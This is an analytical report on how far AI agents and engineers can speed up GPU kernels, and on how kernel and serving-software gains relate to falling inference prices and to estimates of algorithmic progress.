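A chip's peak speed is fixed, so each improvement to a kernel leaves less room for further speedup. Raising utilization from 35% to 75% makes a kernel 2.1 times as fast, while going from 75% to 85% makes it only 13% faster.

Automated searches show the same pattern. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that ran over a thousand agents at once on the 235 problems of NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench. Scores rose throughout, but 73 to 85% of the rise came in the first 15% of the run. The first 2% of the kernels tested produced 81% of the gain.

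The score makes the slowdown look sharper than it was, because the same speedup adds less to the score as a kernel nears the hardware limit. On single operations, the average score rose from 0.747 to 0.893. For a kernel whose limit is ten times the baseline's speed, that is a rise from 2.5 to 4.8 times the baseline's speed. If 80% of the rise in score came early, the rest of the search still made the kernel about 16% faster.

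The gains from NVIDIA's kernel-writing agent depended on how much each kernel had already been tuned. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, worked on several kernels for one to seven days each. The table shows how much faster its kernels ran than expert versions.

| Kernel | Expert version | Search time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal attention | NVIDIA's cuDNN library | 7 days | 1.004–1.035x |
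| Triangle attention, for protein models | NVIDIA's cuEquivariance library | 7 days | 1.05–1.06x |
| 4-bit grouped matrix multiplication | OpenAI's Triton version | 1 day | 1.10x |
| Sparse attention | MiniMax's version | 1 day | 1.49x |
| 8-bit mixture-of-experts layer | FlashInfer-Bench version | 1 day | 1.60x |
| Gated delta net | Flash Linear Attention library | 7 days | Up to 4.1x |

Ordinary attention is one of the most heavily tuned kernels in AI, and a week of searching gained at most 3.5% over cuDNN. The agent could also learn from the source code of the best open attention kernel. The much newer gated delta net had far more room for improvement. But a new kernel doesn't guarantee a large gain, since the 4-bit multiplication gained only 10%.

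A search can also stall before it reaches the hardware limit, so a plateau may mean only that the search needs a new design. Chen and colleagues' agent explored more than 500 ideas for ordinary attention and progressed in jumps separated by plateaus. In the Amazon run, one low-precision kernel went from 6.25 to 27.36 times the baseline's speed, although 76 of the 270 steps on that path brought no improvement or made it slower.

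The Amazon kernels still had some room to improve at the end. By the benchmark's estimates, perfect kernels would run about 10 times as fast as the baseline on ordinary operations and 38 times as fast on low-precision ones. The Amazon kernels averaged about 4 times as fast on ordinary operations and 9 times on low-precision ones. They could therefore get at most about 2.5 times faster on the former and 4 times faster on the latter, and real kernels may never reach the estimated limit.

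Agents can get closer to the hardware's limit on simpler tasks. PyTorch's KernelAgent reached 89% of the H100's limit on 100 basic KernelBench tasks, and much of the gain came in the first round. The 89% measures how busy the arithmetic units or the memory system were, whichever was higher. A kernel that moves data unnecessarily can keep the memory system busy and score well, so this figure isn't comparable with the 10.7% of the roofline that GPT-5.5 reached on Alibaba's production operations.

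### FlashAttention on three generations of chips

FlashAttention's history shows gains both running out and being renewed. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports that the original version reached 25 to 40% of the A100's peak throughput. The second version reached 50 to 73% by dividing the work better among the chip's processors and doing less arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications. Tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80 to 90%, so little room for improvement remained on that chip.

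FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the H100's theoretical peak speed. The new chip could load data and multiply matrices in the background while its other units worked, but the older kernel didn't use this ability. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) had some threads load data while others computed the softmax for one block as the chip multiplied matrices for another. This kernel reached up to 75%.

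FlashAttention-3 does not run on the H100's successor, the B200, which lacks the H100's matrix instructions. FlashAttention-2 does run on the B200, but NVIDIA reports that FlashAttention-4 is 3.6 times as fast on long texts. FlashAttention-4 reaches up to 71% of the B200's peak, so FlashAttention-2 must reach about 20%.

| Kernel | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | 25–40% | | |
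| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | 50–73% | 35% | About 20% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | | Up to 75% | Does not run |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | | | Up to 71% |

Old kernels run faster on new chips, but their speed improves much less than the chips' peak speed. From the A100 to the B200, peak speed for 16-bit matrix multiplication rose about sevenfold, from 312 to 2,250 trillion operations per second, while FlashAttention-2 became only about twice as fast. Engineers had to rewrite the kernel to get the rest of the improvement.

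The best versions of the kernel reached 73% utilization on the A100, 75% on the H100 and 71% on the B200, so each rewrite restored utilization to roughly the same level instead of raising it further. These figures cover only one kernel and are peaks under favorable conditions, but they suggest that the gains from each rewrite mostly make up for the utilization lost on each new chip.

New chips cause this problem partly because their components improve at different rates. The table shows how many clock cycles a processor needs for one attention tile of 128 by 128 scores, following the reasoning in *FlashAttention-4*.

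| Chip | Matrix multiplication | Exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2,048 cycles | 1,024 cycles |
| B200 | 1,024 cycles | 1,024 cycles |
| B300 | 1,024 cycles | 512 cycles |

On the H100, a kernel could compute the exponentials during the matrix multiplications and finish them first. On the B200, the two take equally long, so engineers moved some exponentials to other units. The B300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, which makes moving them less useful.

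A more recent kernel shows how quickly such tricks can lose their value. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) replaced all the exponentials in one version of attention with faster approximations and removed a correction step. On the B200, this version's forward pass ran 13% faster than FlashAttention-4 and reached up to 79% of the chip's peak. On the GB300, which uses the B300 chip, their measurements imply it was about 1% slower than FlashAttention-4, although the test used somewhat different inputs.

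The same work has some of the clearest evidence of saturation. In one test on the B200, the matrix units were busy for about 2,048 of every 2,125 clock cycles, so removing all the idle time would have raised throughput by only 3.7%. This kernel can still fall short of the advertised peak, probably because the power limit keeps the chip below the clock speed used to calculate that peak.

However, this test used dense attention, in which every token attends to every other. Most language models use causal attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. With causal attention, the new kernels were 3.1% faster than FlashAttention-4 overall, but their forward pass was 1.5% slower. Some of the speedup also required giving up some accuracy. The largest relative error in one dense-attention gradient was 1.5%, compared with 0.24% for FlashAttention-4.

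### New number formats and model designs

A new number format can reopen the gap between a kernel's speed and the chip's peak, even on a chip that engineers have already mastered. The H100 multiplies 8-bit matrices twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but calculates exponentials no faster. It also accepts 8-bit inputs in fewer memory layouts, so a kernel has to rearrange some of its data. Shah and colleagues' 8-bit kernel ran at nearly 1,200 trillion operations per second, faster than their 16-bit kernel but only about 60% of the chip's 8-bit peak.

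The shift to 4-bit numbers has created more work of this kind. The low-precision kernels in SOL-ExecBench have the most room for improvement, according to *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool behind the benchmark's hardware limits. In *FLAMIA* (2026), engineers at Yandex started from an existing 4-bit attention kernel for the forward pass, but wrote their own 8-bit version and the backward-pass kernels that training needs.

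Even chips of the same generation can need different kernels. According to *MpFA* (2026), attention kernels written for Nvidia's consumer Blackwell GPUs can't fully use data-center Blackwell GPUs, which have an extra on-chip memory for the results of matrix multiplications.

New model designs have a similar effect. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) chose the problems in their benchmark, *SOL-ExecBench*, from 7,400 pieces of computation they extracted from 124 AI models. They say a single leading model may contain dozens of operations that need specialized kernels, and that manual optimization can't keep up indefinitely with both new chips and new models.

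A small mathematical change can make part of a kernel unnecessary. PyTorch's *Generalized Dot Product Attention* describes a design that replaces softmax with a function applied to each number separately. FlashAttention-4 assigns some threads to correct earlier results whenever a larger score appears during softmax. The new design doesn't need this correction, so the engineers removed that stage and reorganized the rest of the kernel.

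AI models can make these adaptations quickly. After Chen and colleagues' agent had spent a week on ordinary attention, it took about 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share stored data. The adapted kernel was up to 7% faster than cuDNN. *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernels NVIDIA's agents wrote for Kimi Delta Attention, another recent design, ran 2.05 times as fast on average as the official ones.

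### Kernels for each request shape

Developers can also find new gains on the same chip and model by writing separate kernels for different input sizes. The model's design fixes some dimensions of a matrix multiplication, but others depend on how many requests arrive together and how long they are, so a general kernel trades speed at some sizes for speed at others.

*Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, by Li, Khudia and Jin, describes Proteus, a system at the data company Databricks that writes kernels for particular shapes. Databricks reports that on the B200, its kernels for parts of Qwen 3.5 122B ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best versions in vLLM. It gives speedups only for individual kernels, not for the whole model.

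The one kernel the engineers describe in detail gained less. It performs a step of text generation in a gated delta net, and the existing version took 0.025 milliseconds. The first correct candidate was slower. Proteus then searched for a separate version for each shape and found one that was 1.5 times as fast for a single request and another that was 1.6 times as fast for a batch of four. Neither can safely replace the general kernel at other sizes.

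Specialization was rarely worthwhile when people wrote every kernel. A company that wanted versions of 30 operations for 20 input shapes on three types of chip would need 1,800 kernels. At two weeks each, the low end of Meta's estimate for an expert, they would take about 70 years of work. Agents can write that many versions in parallel, but someone still has to check that each is correct. Databricks found that checking kernels, which requires repeated runs on real GPUs, had become the bottleneck.

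The serving software also has to choose the right kernel for each request. Ye and colleagues combined specialized kernels with a program that makes this choice. This sped up two data-analysis methods by 1.42 to 2.12x across more than 400 shapes, so specialization can work for more than a few selected sizes.

These gains run out too. Once the common shapes have good kernels, further versions cover increasingly rare requests. A new model with different dimensions brings new shapes, but optimizing for them only restores the advantage the company had with the old model.

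### Designs that were once too slow to try

Automated kernel tuning may have a larger effect on which models developers choose to build. Suppose a new design needs 30% less computation than the standard one, but its untuned kernels run at half the utilization. The new design would take 1.4 times as long to run as the standard one (0.7 ÷ 0.5), so researchers might reject it. With equally good kernels, it would take only 0.7 times as long. Tuning the kernels doubles the new design's speed, and switching from the standard design to the tuned one makes the developer's models 1.43 times as fast.

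Better programming tools have already made such tests easier. *FlashAttention-4* is written in a Python-based language that cuts compile times by a factor of 20 to 30, and other developers have built new variants of attention on top of it. The kernel's developers say that people with only a few months of GPU experience can now contribute. AI agents could make experiments easier still, but no one seems to have measured how many successful designs would otherwise have failed for lack of good kernels.

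This gain could recur, because a better design reduces the computation needed instead of just using the chip more fully. How often it recurs depends on how many good designs remain to be found, which kernel benchmarks can't measure.

### A higher level or faster growth?

An illustrative example shows why renewal alone doesn't speed up growth. Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every 24 months. Utilization starts at 25%, and engineers raise it steadily to 45% over 18 months, after which it stays there. If AI models do the same work in one month, average utilization over the generation rises from 37.5% to 44.6%:

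engineers: (18 × 35% + 6 × 45%) ÷ 24 = 37.5%

AI models: (1 × 35% + 23 × 45%) ÷ 24 = 44.6%

The 35% is the average during the climb. The chips do 44.6 ÷ 37.5 ≈ 1.19 times as much work over the generation. The next chip starts at 25% again, so the gain repeats. The table assumes that peak speed doubles with each generation.

| Chip generation | Peak speed | Average output with engineers | Average output with AI models | Advantage |
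|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 37.5 | 44.6 | 1.19x |
| Second | 200 | 75.0 | 89.2 | 1.19x |
| Third | 400 | 150.0 | 178.3 | 1.19x |

Output doubles each generation in both cases. Tuning gives the company a one-time 1.19x advantage, which it must keep tuning new chips to maintain. If the gain compounded, the advantage would grow to 1.41x in the second generation and 1.68x in the third. At the 2.5x annual growth of chip sales, a 1.19x gain equals about 69 days of growth.

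Fast tuning helps most with training runs that start soon after new chips arrive. One month after a chip arrives, the AI models have reached 45% utilization, while the engineers would have reached about 26%, so the chips do 1.7 times as much work. The advantage then shrinks and disappears after 18 months.

The 18 months is an assumption, but delays this long do occur. NVIDIA described the H100's design in 2022, and FlashAttention-3 appeared in July 2024. But other kernels that used the chip's new instructions came out earlier, including some in NVIDIA's cuDNN library. Companies can also prepare software before a chip is available, and their starting utilization may be above 25%.

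If new chips came every 12 months instead of every 24, engineers would never finish tuning one before the next arrived, and the AI models' advantage would be 1.39x. If chips still came every 24 months but the models reached 55% utilization instead of 45%, the advantage would be 1.45x. Either change would speed up growth while it was happening, but growth would then return to its old rate.

### What would make the gains compound

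AI models could raise the growth rate if they helped improve the chips themselves. If they cut peak speed's doubling time from 24 months to 18, chips would be 16 times as fast after six years instead of 8 times, and the gap would keep widening.

Kernel work may contribute to better chip designs. Lin and colleagues argue that kernels and hardware reinforce each other, because designers learn which features to add from the kernels that new models need, and those features allow faster kernels. The B300's faster exponentials fit this account, since exponentials were a bottleneck on the B200, but they don't show that AI models sped up the design. Google has used circuits from AlphaEvolve in its chips but hasn't published their effect on performance.

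Designing models to suit the hardware could also make the gains compound. If AI systems found a design in each chip generation that needed 10% less computation than the best design humans would have found, and each discovery built on the last, the advantage would grow from 1.11x to 1.23x and then 1.37x. Unlike gains in utilization, these gains aren't capped by the chip's peak performance, although good designs could become harder to find.

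The most useful data for deciding between these possibilities would be monthly average utilization on the same workloads, starting from each chip's launch. If the gains are running out, new chips should start closer to their final utilization, leaving less for AI models to improve. If the gains recur without compounding, utilization should drop with each new chip and then recover faster than it did before AI models did the tuning.

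Benchmarks with a fixed hardware limit could provide part of this record. When NVIDIA released SOL-ExecBench in March 2026, its agent's kernels had a median score of 0.732. By November, the Amazon system's averages on the public leaderboards were 0.82 for ordinary operations and 0.91 for low-precision ones. The scores are averaged differently, but they suggest agents closed much of the remaining gap to the hardware limit within eight months. Running the same problems on the next generation of chips would show how far the scores fall and how quickly agents can raise them again.

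Researchers can't detect compounding gains from better chips or model designs with utilization data alone. They would need to track the computing time needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, and separate the contributions of chips, kernels and model design. If AI systems are causing compounding gains, the yearly improvement from chips or model designs should grow as those systems get better.

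## How much of the fall in inference prices comes from kernels and serving software?

Better kernels and serving software probably account for less than half of the fall in inference prices, and much of the rest seems to come from smaller and better-trained models. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. OpenAI's two reported savings from GPT-5.6 Sol's work would explain about 14% of one year's fall. Software as a whole contributes more than that, but its share is uncertain because price studies measure it together with model improvements.

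### What has become cheaper

The 13-fold figure comes from Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. Prices fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. The annual fall was 16- to 19-fold in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

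One of their examples is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model reached that score for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop.

Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. They drop at a rate of 75x a year at first, but only 4.7x two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Part of the fall is therefore a fall in profit, which has nothing to do with how well the chips run:

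price per task = tokens per task × cost per token ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Faster kernels reduce only the cost per token, but prices also depend on margins. A company that cuts its margin from 80% to 60% halves its price even if its costs stay the same, and one that sells at a loss can charge even less.

The number of tokens per task can change in either direction. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3 to 18x a year, although the price per token generally fell. Newer models were larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning. More recently, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to get more done per token. Its agent software also limits the output of each tool to 10,000 tokens by default, so the model has less text to read.

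The cost per token also depends on how fast each user receives the answer. Large batches use the chip efficiently but make each user wait longer. In one test from *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output of each GPU from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. A fair test of serving software therefore has to hold the model, the chip and this speed constant.

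### Dividing up the fall

Gundlach and colleagues divided the price fall into three parts, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They looked at models that offered the best score for their price when they came out, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They measured the fall for open models, which any company can host. Competition should keep the prices of these models close to cost, so a faster fall among other models suggests shrinking profit margins.
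2. They divided the open models' fall by the yearly improvement in what a dollar of hardware can do.
3. They attributed the remainder to algorithmic progress.

The table shows the results of this method for GPQA Diamond and a set of competition mathematics problems. The total is the fall in price for all models. Because the factors multiply, each percentage is a share of the total's logarithm.

| Part of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
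|---|---|---|
| Shrinking margins | 1.15x (9%) | 2.5x (37%) |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43x (21%) | 1.43x (15%) |
| Remainder | 3.2x (70%) | 3.3x (48%) |
| Total | 5.3x | 11.7x |

The remainder includes kernels and serving software, but also better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. The estimate of the remainder is also imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5x to 6.8x on GPQA Diamond.

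The hardware row may be slightly too high. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware costs fall 30% a year, which is a 1.43x improvement. But the Epoch AI estimate they used has performance per dollar rising about 30% a year, which is 1.3x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which builds on their results, gives the hardware component as 1.3x. With that figure, the remainder on GPQA Diamond would be 3.5x.

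Lower precision can produce a large saving, but only once for each change of format. SemiAnalysis compared INT4 and NVFP4 versions of Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 on Nvidia's B200, whose matrix units support NVFP4 directly. The INT4 versions cost 2.45 to 2.74 times as much per token as the NVFP4 versions. Both formats use 4 bits, so most of the saving probably came from faster arithmetic rather than from using fewer bits.

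Replacing the model can save even more. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Terra matches the older GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price, and OpenAI charges 80% less for Luna than for Sol. Some of these price differences may come from changes in margin.

Cheaper hardware and better software would leave much of the 725-fold price drop on GPQA Diamond unexplained. If hardware became cheaper by 1.43x a year, it would account for a factor of 1.7 over 18 months. Even if software had also made the chips ten times as productive, a factor of about 43 would remain. That would have to come from a smaller model, fewer tokens per answer, lower precision and a lower profit margin.

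### How serving software saves computing power

Serving software is mostly designed to keep batches full, so that many users share each loading of the model's weights. Suppose a server processes four requests together, and their answers are 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens long. If it waits for the whole batch to finish before adding more, it runs 1,000 steps with four places each but uses only 1,600 of the 4,000 places. With continuous batching, the scheduler fills the empty places by replacing any finished requests with waiting ones after every step.

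Memory also limits the size of a batch. A model stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. A simple server reserves enough memory for the longest answer it allows. If it reserves space for 8,000 tokens per request and the average request uses 2,000, three quarters of that memory stays empty. A paged cache instead allocates memory as the text grows, in small blocks of, for example, 16 tokens. Each request then wastes at most 15 tokens' worth of space, so nearly four times as many requests fit on the chip.

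The server can also reuse a cache when several requests begin with the same text. This matters most for agents, which send the model their instructions and full history again after every action. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents now dominate production traffic and that over 95% of the tokens in such work can come from a cache. In its benchmark of recorded coding sessions, the median input is 140,000 tokens, and the median share that a server could in theory reuse is 99.2%. For a request with both median values, the server would have to process only 1,120 new tokens.

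Servers can reuse a cache only if the beginning of the text matches exactly. OpenAI's agent software therefore adds new messages and tool results at the end of the history and never edits earlier parts. Caches also take up space, so servers move them from GPU memory to ordinary memory and then to disk.

Some model designs make it harder to reuse earlier computation. Most attention layers in Kimi K3 compress all earlier text into a fixed-size state, which reduces memory use but lets the server resume only from points where it saved a copy of that state. The serving system vLLM saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt.

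The saving from cached tokens barely affects the price trends for short questions. Gundlach and colleagues left cached tokens out of their GPQA Diamond costs because there were so few, but had to include them for a benchmark of software engineering tasks. Serving software may therefore explain more of the fall in price for agents' work than for science questions.

Another technique separates the processing of prompts from the generation of answers. A prompt's tokens can go through the model together, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, while generation mostly waits for memory. If the same GPUs do both, each long prompt interrupts the answers in progress. In a separated system:

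1. One group of GPUs processes the prompt and builds its key-value cache.
2. The system sends the cache over the network to a second group.
3. The second group generates the answer in a batch with many others.

Operators can then choose the number of GPUs and the batch size for each group independently. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) tested DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia GPUs and found that separation increased throughput at almost every response speed. On AMD's MI355X, it helped only with large batches and slow responses, which they attribute to poorly optimized kernels. Because the gain from a serving technique can depend on kernels, it is hard to separate their contributions to the price fall.

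Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the large model has to run. If a draft model proposes *k* tokens and the large model accepts each one with probability *a*, independently of the others, a single pass of the large model produces on average:

tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With three proposed tokens and an 80% acceptance rate, the main model produces an average of 2.95 tokens per pass instead of one. Raising the acceptance rate to 89% gives 3.39, or 15% more, the same gain OpenAI reported from improving its draft model. Some models use extra layers of their own to propose the next few tokens, which is called multi-token prediction.

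Large mixture-of-experts models benefit from spreading their experts across many chips. Suppose each layer has 128 experts, each token uses eight of them, and every GPU handles 256 requests at a time. In a group of eight GPUs, each GPU holds 16 experts per layer, and each expert receives an average of 128 tokens per step. In a group of 64, each GPU holds two experts per layer, and each expert receives an average of 1,024 tokens. Each GPU then loads an eighth as many expert weights and uses each weight for eight times as many tokens, but the GPUs have to exchange far more data.

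SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K2.5's peak throughput rose from 4,021 tokens per second per GPU on B200 servers to 12,587 on a GB200 rack, where the model's experts could be spread across more GPUs. This 3.1x gain comes partly from hardware, because the rack has fast links between 72 GPUs and the servers link only eight. The gain also depends on large batches. In Patel and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek R1, a GB200 produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 when each user received 60 tokens per second, but had almost no advantage at 130.

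### The same chips with newer software

The best evidence on software comes from tests that keep the model and the chip fixed. SemiAnalysis regularly reruns its InferenceX benchmark (formerly InferenceMAX) as new software comes out. The table includes results from *InferenceX v2* and other SemiAnalysis articles. It also includes results for SGLang, an open-source serving system, from PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang*, and Nvidia's results on an industry benchmark from NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*.

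| Chip | Model | Period | Change in throughput | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | DeepSeek R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | None | Patel and colleagues |
| Nvidia GB200 | DeepSeek R1 | Just over a month | 1.2x | Patel and colleagues |
| Nvidia B200 | DeepSeek R1 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Up to 2x | Patel and colleagues |
| AMD MI355X | DeepSeek R1 | December 2025 to January 2026 | Up to 2x | Patel and colleagues |
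| Nvidia GB300 | DeepSeek R1 | Six months | 2.8x | NAND Research |
| Nvidia GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April to June 2026 | 5x | PyTorch |
| AMD MI355X | Kimi K2.5 | 25 days | 7.7x | SemiAnalysis |

The gains are largest when the chip or the model is new. The H200, the oldest chip in the table, gained nothing in four months because its software was already close to the theoretical peak for this model. At the other extreme, the 7.7x gain followed a fix to the way vLLM called an attention kernel in AMD's library. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100x improvement within 26 days. A gain that large probably reflects poor initial performance more than good final performance.

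The 5x gain on DeepSeek V4 Pro came from several changes. At about 50 tokens per second per user, throughput per GPU rose from roughly 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second, but only the later test used multi-token prediction. If multi-token prediction helped as much as speculative decoding helped Beam (1.9 to 3.0x), the other changes account for a gain of 1.7 to 2.7x.

None of these tests isolates the effect of kernels. Patel and colleagues think the GB200's 20% gain probably came from better kernels for spreading experts across chips. Nvidia claims a gain of up to 5x on the GB200 in four months for work that needs fast responses. According to IT-Online, the company credits faster kernels, GPUs' direct access to each other's memory, and a feature that prepares the next kernel before the current one finishes. It doesn't say how much each contributed.

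The H200's flat result suggests that these gains stop as the software matures, so it would be a mistake to extend them over a whole year. If they did continue at the same rate, a 2.8x gain in six months would become 7.7x in twelve, more than half of a 13-fold fall in price on a logarithmic scale.

Gains from software also overlap with gains from hardware. Suppose a new chip has twice the peak speed per dollar of the old one, but its early software achieves only half the old chip's utilization. The cost per token is unchanged at launch and halves once the software catches up. The benchmark shows a 2x software gain and the chip's specifications show a 2x hardware gain, but the total gain is 2x, not 4x. A study that counts the chip's full peak speed as a hardware gain has already included most of the later software improvement.

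### Estimating the software share

OpenAI's gains of 1.25x from kernels and 1.15x from its draft model, or about 1.44x together, allow a rough estimate for one company. On a logarithmic scale, their share of a 13-fold fall in price is:

ln 1.44 / ln 13 = 0.365 / 2.565 ≈ 14%

About 9 percentage points come from the kernel work and 5 from the better draft model. Other causes would have to account for the remaining ninefold fall.

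The software's share of the price fall depends on the order of the gains when measured in ordinary percentages, but not when measured in logarithms. If the 1.44x software gain came first, it would lower costs by 31%, about a third of the 92% reduction in a 13-fold price fall. If the ninefold fall from other causes came first, the same software gain would lower the original price by only 3 percentage points.

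The 14% figure assumes that both gains came within one year, but OpenAI gives no dates. The gains would account for 28% of the price fall over the same period if they took six months, and 7% if they took two years. The shorter period is plausible because GPT-5.6 was new when OpenAI published the figures in July 2026, though the company could have used it internally for some time before.

The estimate also assumes that the two gains are separate and apply to all serving costs, that OpenAI passes on all the savings, and that the prices of its models fall at Epoch AI's average rate. If the draft model's gain applies to only 70% of costs, the share is just under 13%. The table shows how the share depends on the size of the software gain and on the price trend.

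| Software gain in one year | Share of a 13x fall (Epoch AI) | Share of a 5.3x fall (Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x (OpenAI's kernel work) | 9% | 13% |
| 1.44x (both OpenAI gains) | 14% | 22% |
| 2x | 27% | 41% |
| 2.8x (the GB300 gain on DeepSeek R1) | 40% | 61% |

The total gain from software could be larger than OpenAI's two figures indicate. They exclude load balancing and configuration, for which the company gives no figures, and any improvements its engineers made without the model.

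The prices of weaker models give a rough upper limit on how much kernels and serving software contributed. If better software helps cheap models as much as expensive ones, it can't have lowered prices by more than the slowest fall at any performance level, unless profit margins rose. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31x a year, while the price of the lowest fell 1.7x. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.3 to 1.43 in the 1.7x fall, which leaves at most 1.2 to 1.3x for software, or 7 to 10% of a 13-fold fall. Epoch AI's rate for two-year-old performance levels, 4.7x a year, gives a looser limit of 3.3 to 3.6x, or about half of a 13-fold fall.

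The true share could be higher than either limit for new, large models. Techniques such as spreading experts across chips do little for a small model that fits on one GPU, and companies have less reason to keep tuning software for models that few customers use. Still, software that all models can share does not easily explain the gap between 1.7x and 31x. Changes in the models and in profit margins are more likely causes.

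### How much of the software gain is the work of AI models

AI-written software can't explain most of the trend so far, because the trend predates it. Epoch AI's main data start in 2023, and Roodman and Bye say coarser evidence extends the same rate back to November 2021. As late as February 2025, METR did not think its agents could replace kernel engineers.

A recent contribution from kernels would also be hard to see in the prices. Adding OpenAI's kernel savings to a 13-fold price fall would make it 16-fold, which is still within the range of falls across Epoch AI's benchmarks.

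OpenAI's 1.44x figure is therefore the main evidence that models have lowered the cost of serving language models, and it covers only one company. The 14% may overstate what the model added, since OpenAI's engineers would probably have found some of the same savings without it.

It is less clear who wrote the code behind the other software gains. Patel and colleagues credit engineers at AMD, Nvidia and the open-source projects for the improvements in their tests. Some of these engineers presumably used coding agents, but the benchmark records only the software's speed, not who wrote it.

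TileRT compiles an entire model into a single kernel that stays on the GPU while the model generates text, which removes the gaps between kernels. On eight B200s, it gave a single user 340 tokens per second, compared with 181 for the fastest conventional system. But it serves only one request at a time, so it increases speed without lowering the cost per token, and each new model design requires a great deal of engineering. According to SemiAnalysis, coding agents speed up TileRT's tuning within known templates, but new kinds of transformation still need expert judgment. Merging everything into one kernel also makes profiler readings less useful, so the agents have less feedback to work from.

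## Are kernel and systems gains counted in estimates of algorithmic progress?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress leave out gains from kernels and other systems software, because they measure how many operations it takes to train a model, not how long those operations take. Estimates based on prices or training time include these gains. A forecaster who combines the two kinds of estimate can count a faster kernel twice or miss it. In the example at the end of this section, the correct total gain is 3.75x, but missing the kernel gain gives 3x and counting it twice gives 4.7x.

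### The factors of effective compute

The effective compute of a training run is the product of six factors:

effective compute = money × chips per dollar × peak speed × utilization × running time × algorithmic efficiency

The first two factors give the number of chips. Multiplying that by each chip's peak speed, the utilization and the running time gives the number of operations the run performs. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much each operation achieves, so it doubles if a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations.

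A faster kernel raises utilization by letting the chips finish the model's arithmetic sooner. The model needs as much arithmetic as before, so algorithmic efficiency stays the same. Counting operations can make a better kernel look worse. In Dao and colleagues' test on GPT-2, FlashAttention ran 5.7 times as fast as ordinary attention while performing 13% more operations.

GPT-3 is an example of how the factors can be separated. According to *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a forum post from about 2024, OpenAI trained the model on 10,000 Nvidia V100s for 14.8 days and performed 3.14 × 10²³ operations. At their peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second each, the chips could have performed 1.6 × 10²⁴ in that time, so utilization was about 20%.

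The post estimates that OpenAI could by then have trained an equally good model with 170 times fewer operations and 413 times less chip time after adjusting for the higher peak speed of newer chips. The extra factor of 2.4 in chip time comes from better utilization and faster number formats. Both totals are rough because they include a guess of 3.5x for methods that OpenAI never published.

### Estimates that count operations

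Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually infer it from what computing power fails to explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity, and gives the standard model as:

C = A × T

Whether estimates of algorithmic progress include kernel gains depends on how researchers measure training compute. If they count operations, the measure already reflects utilization, so kernel gains are not counted as algorithmic progress. If they count chip-hours or dollars, kernel gains are included.

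The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress measures compute by counting operations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year. The calculation used each model's size and amount of training data, so kernel speed could not affect the result.

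In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) also counted operations, but they ran experiments, training small models with and without particular innovations and comparing the compute each needed. Extrapolating to the size of 2023's models, they could account for a 3,360x gain since 2012, or 2.1x a year. Most of it came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of language model, with transformers. They explicitly excluded systems gains such as FlashAttention and methods for dividing training among many chips.

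Newer estimates are much higher but also count operations. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% credible interval of 2x to 50x. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each capability level with the least training compute so far. Better kernels can't explain why these figures are so high. Ho thinks better training data and the growing scale of training runs are both important reasons.

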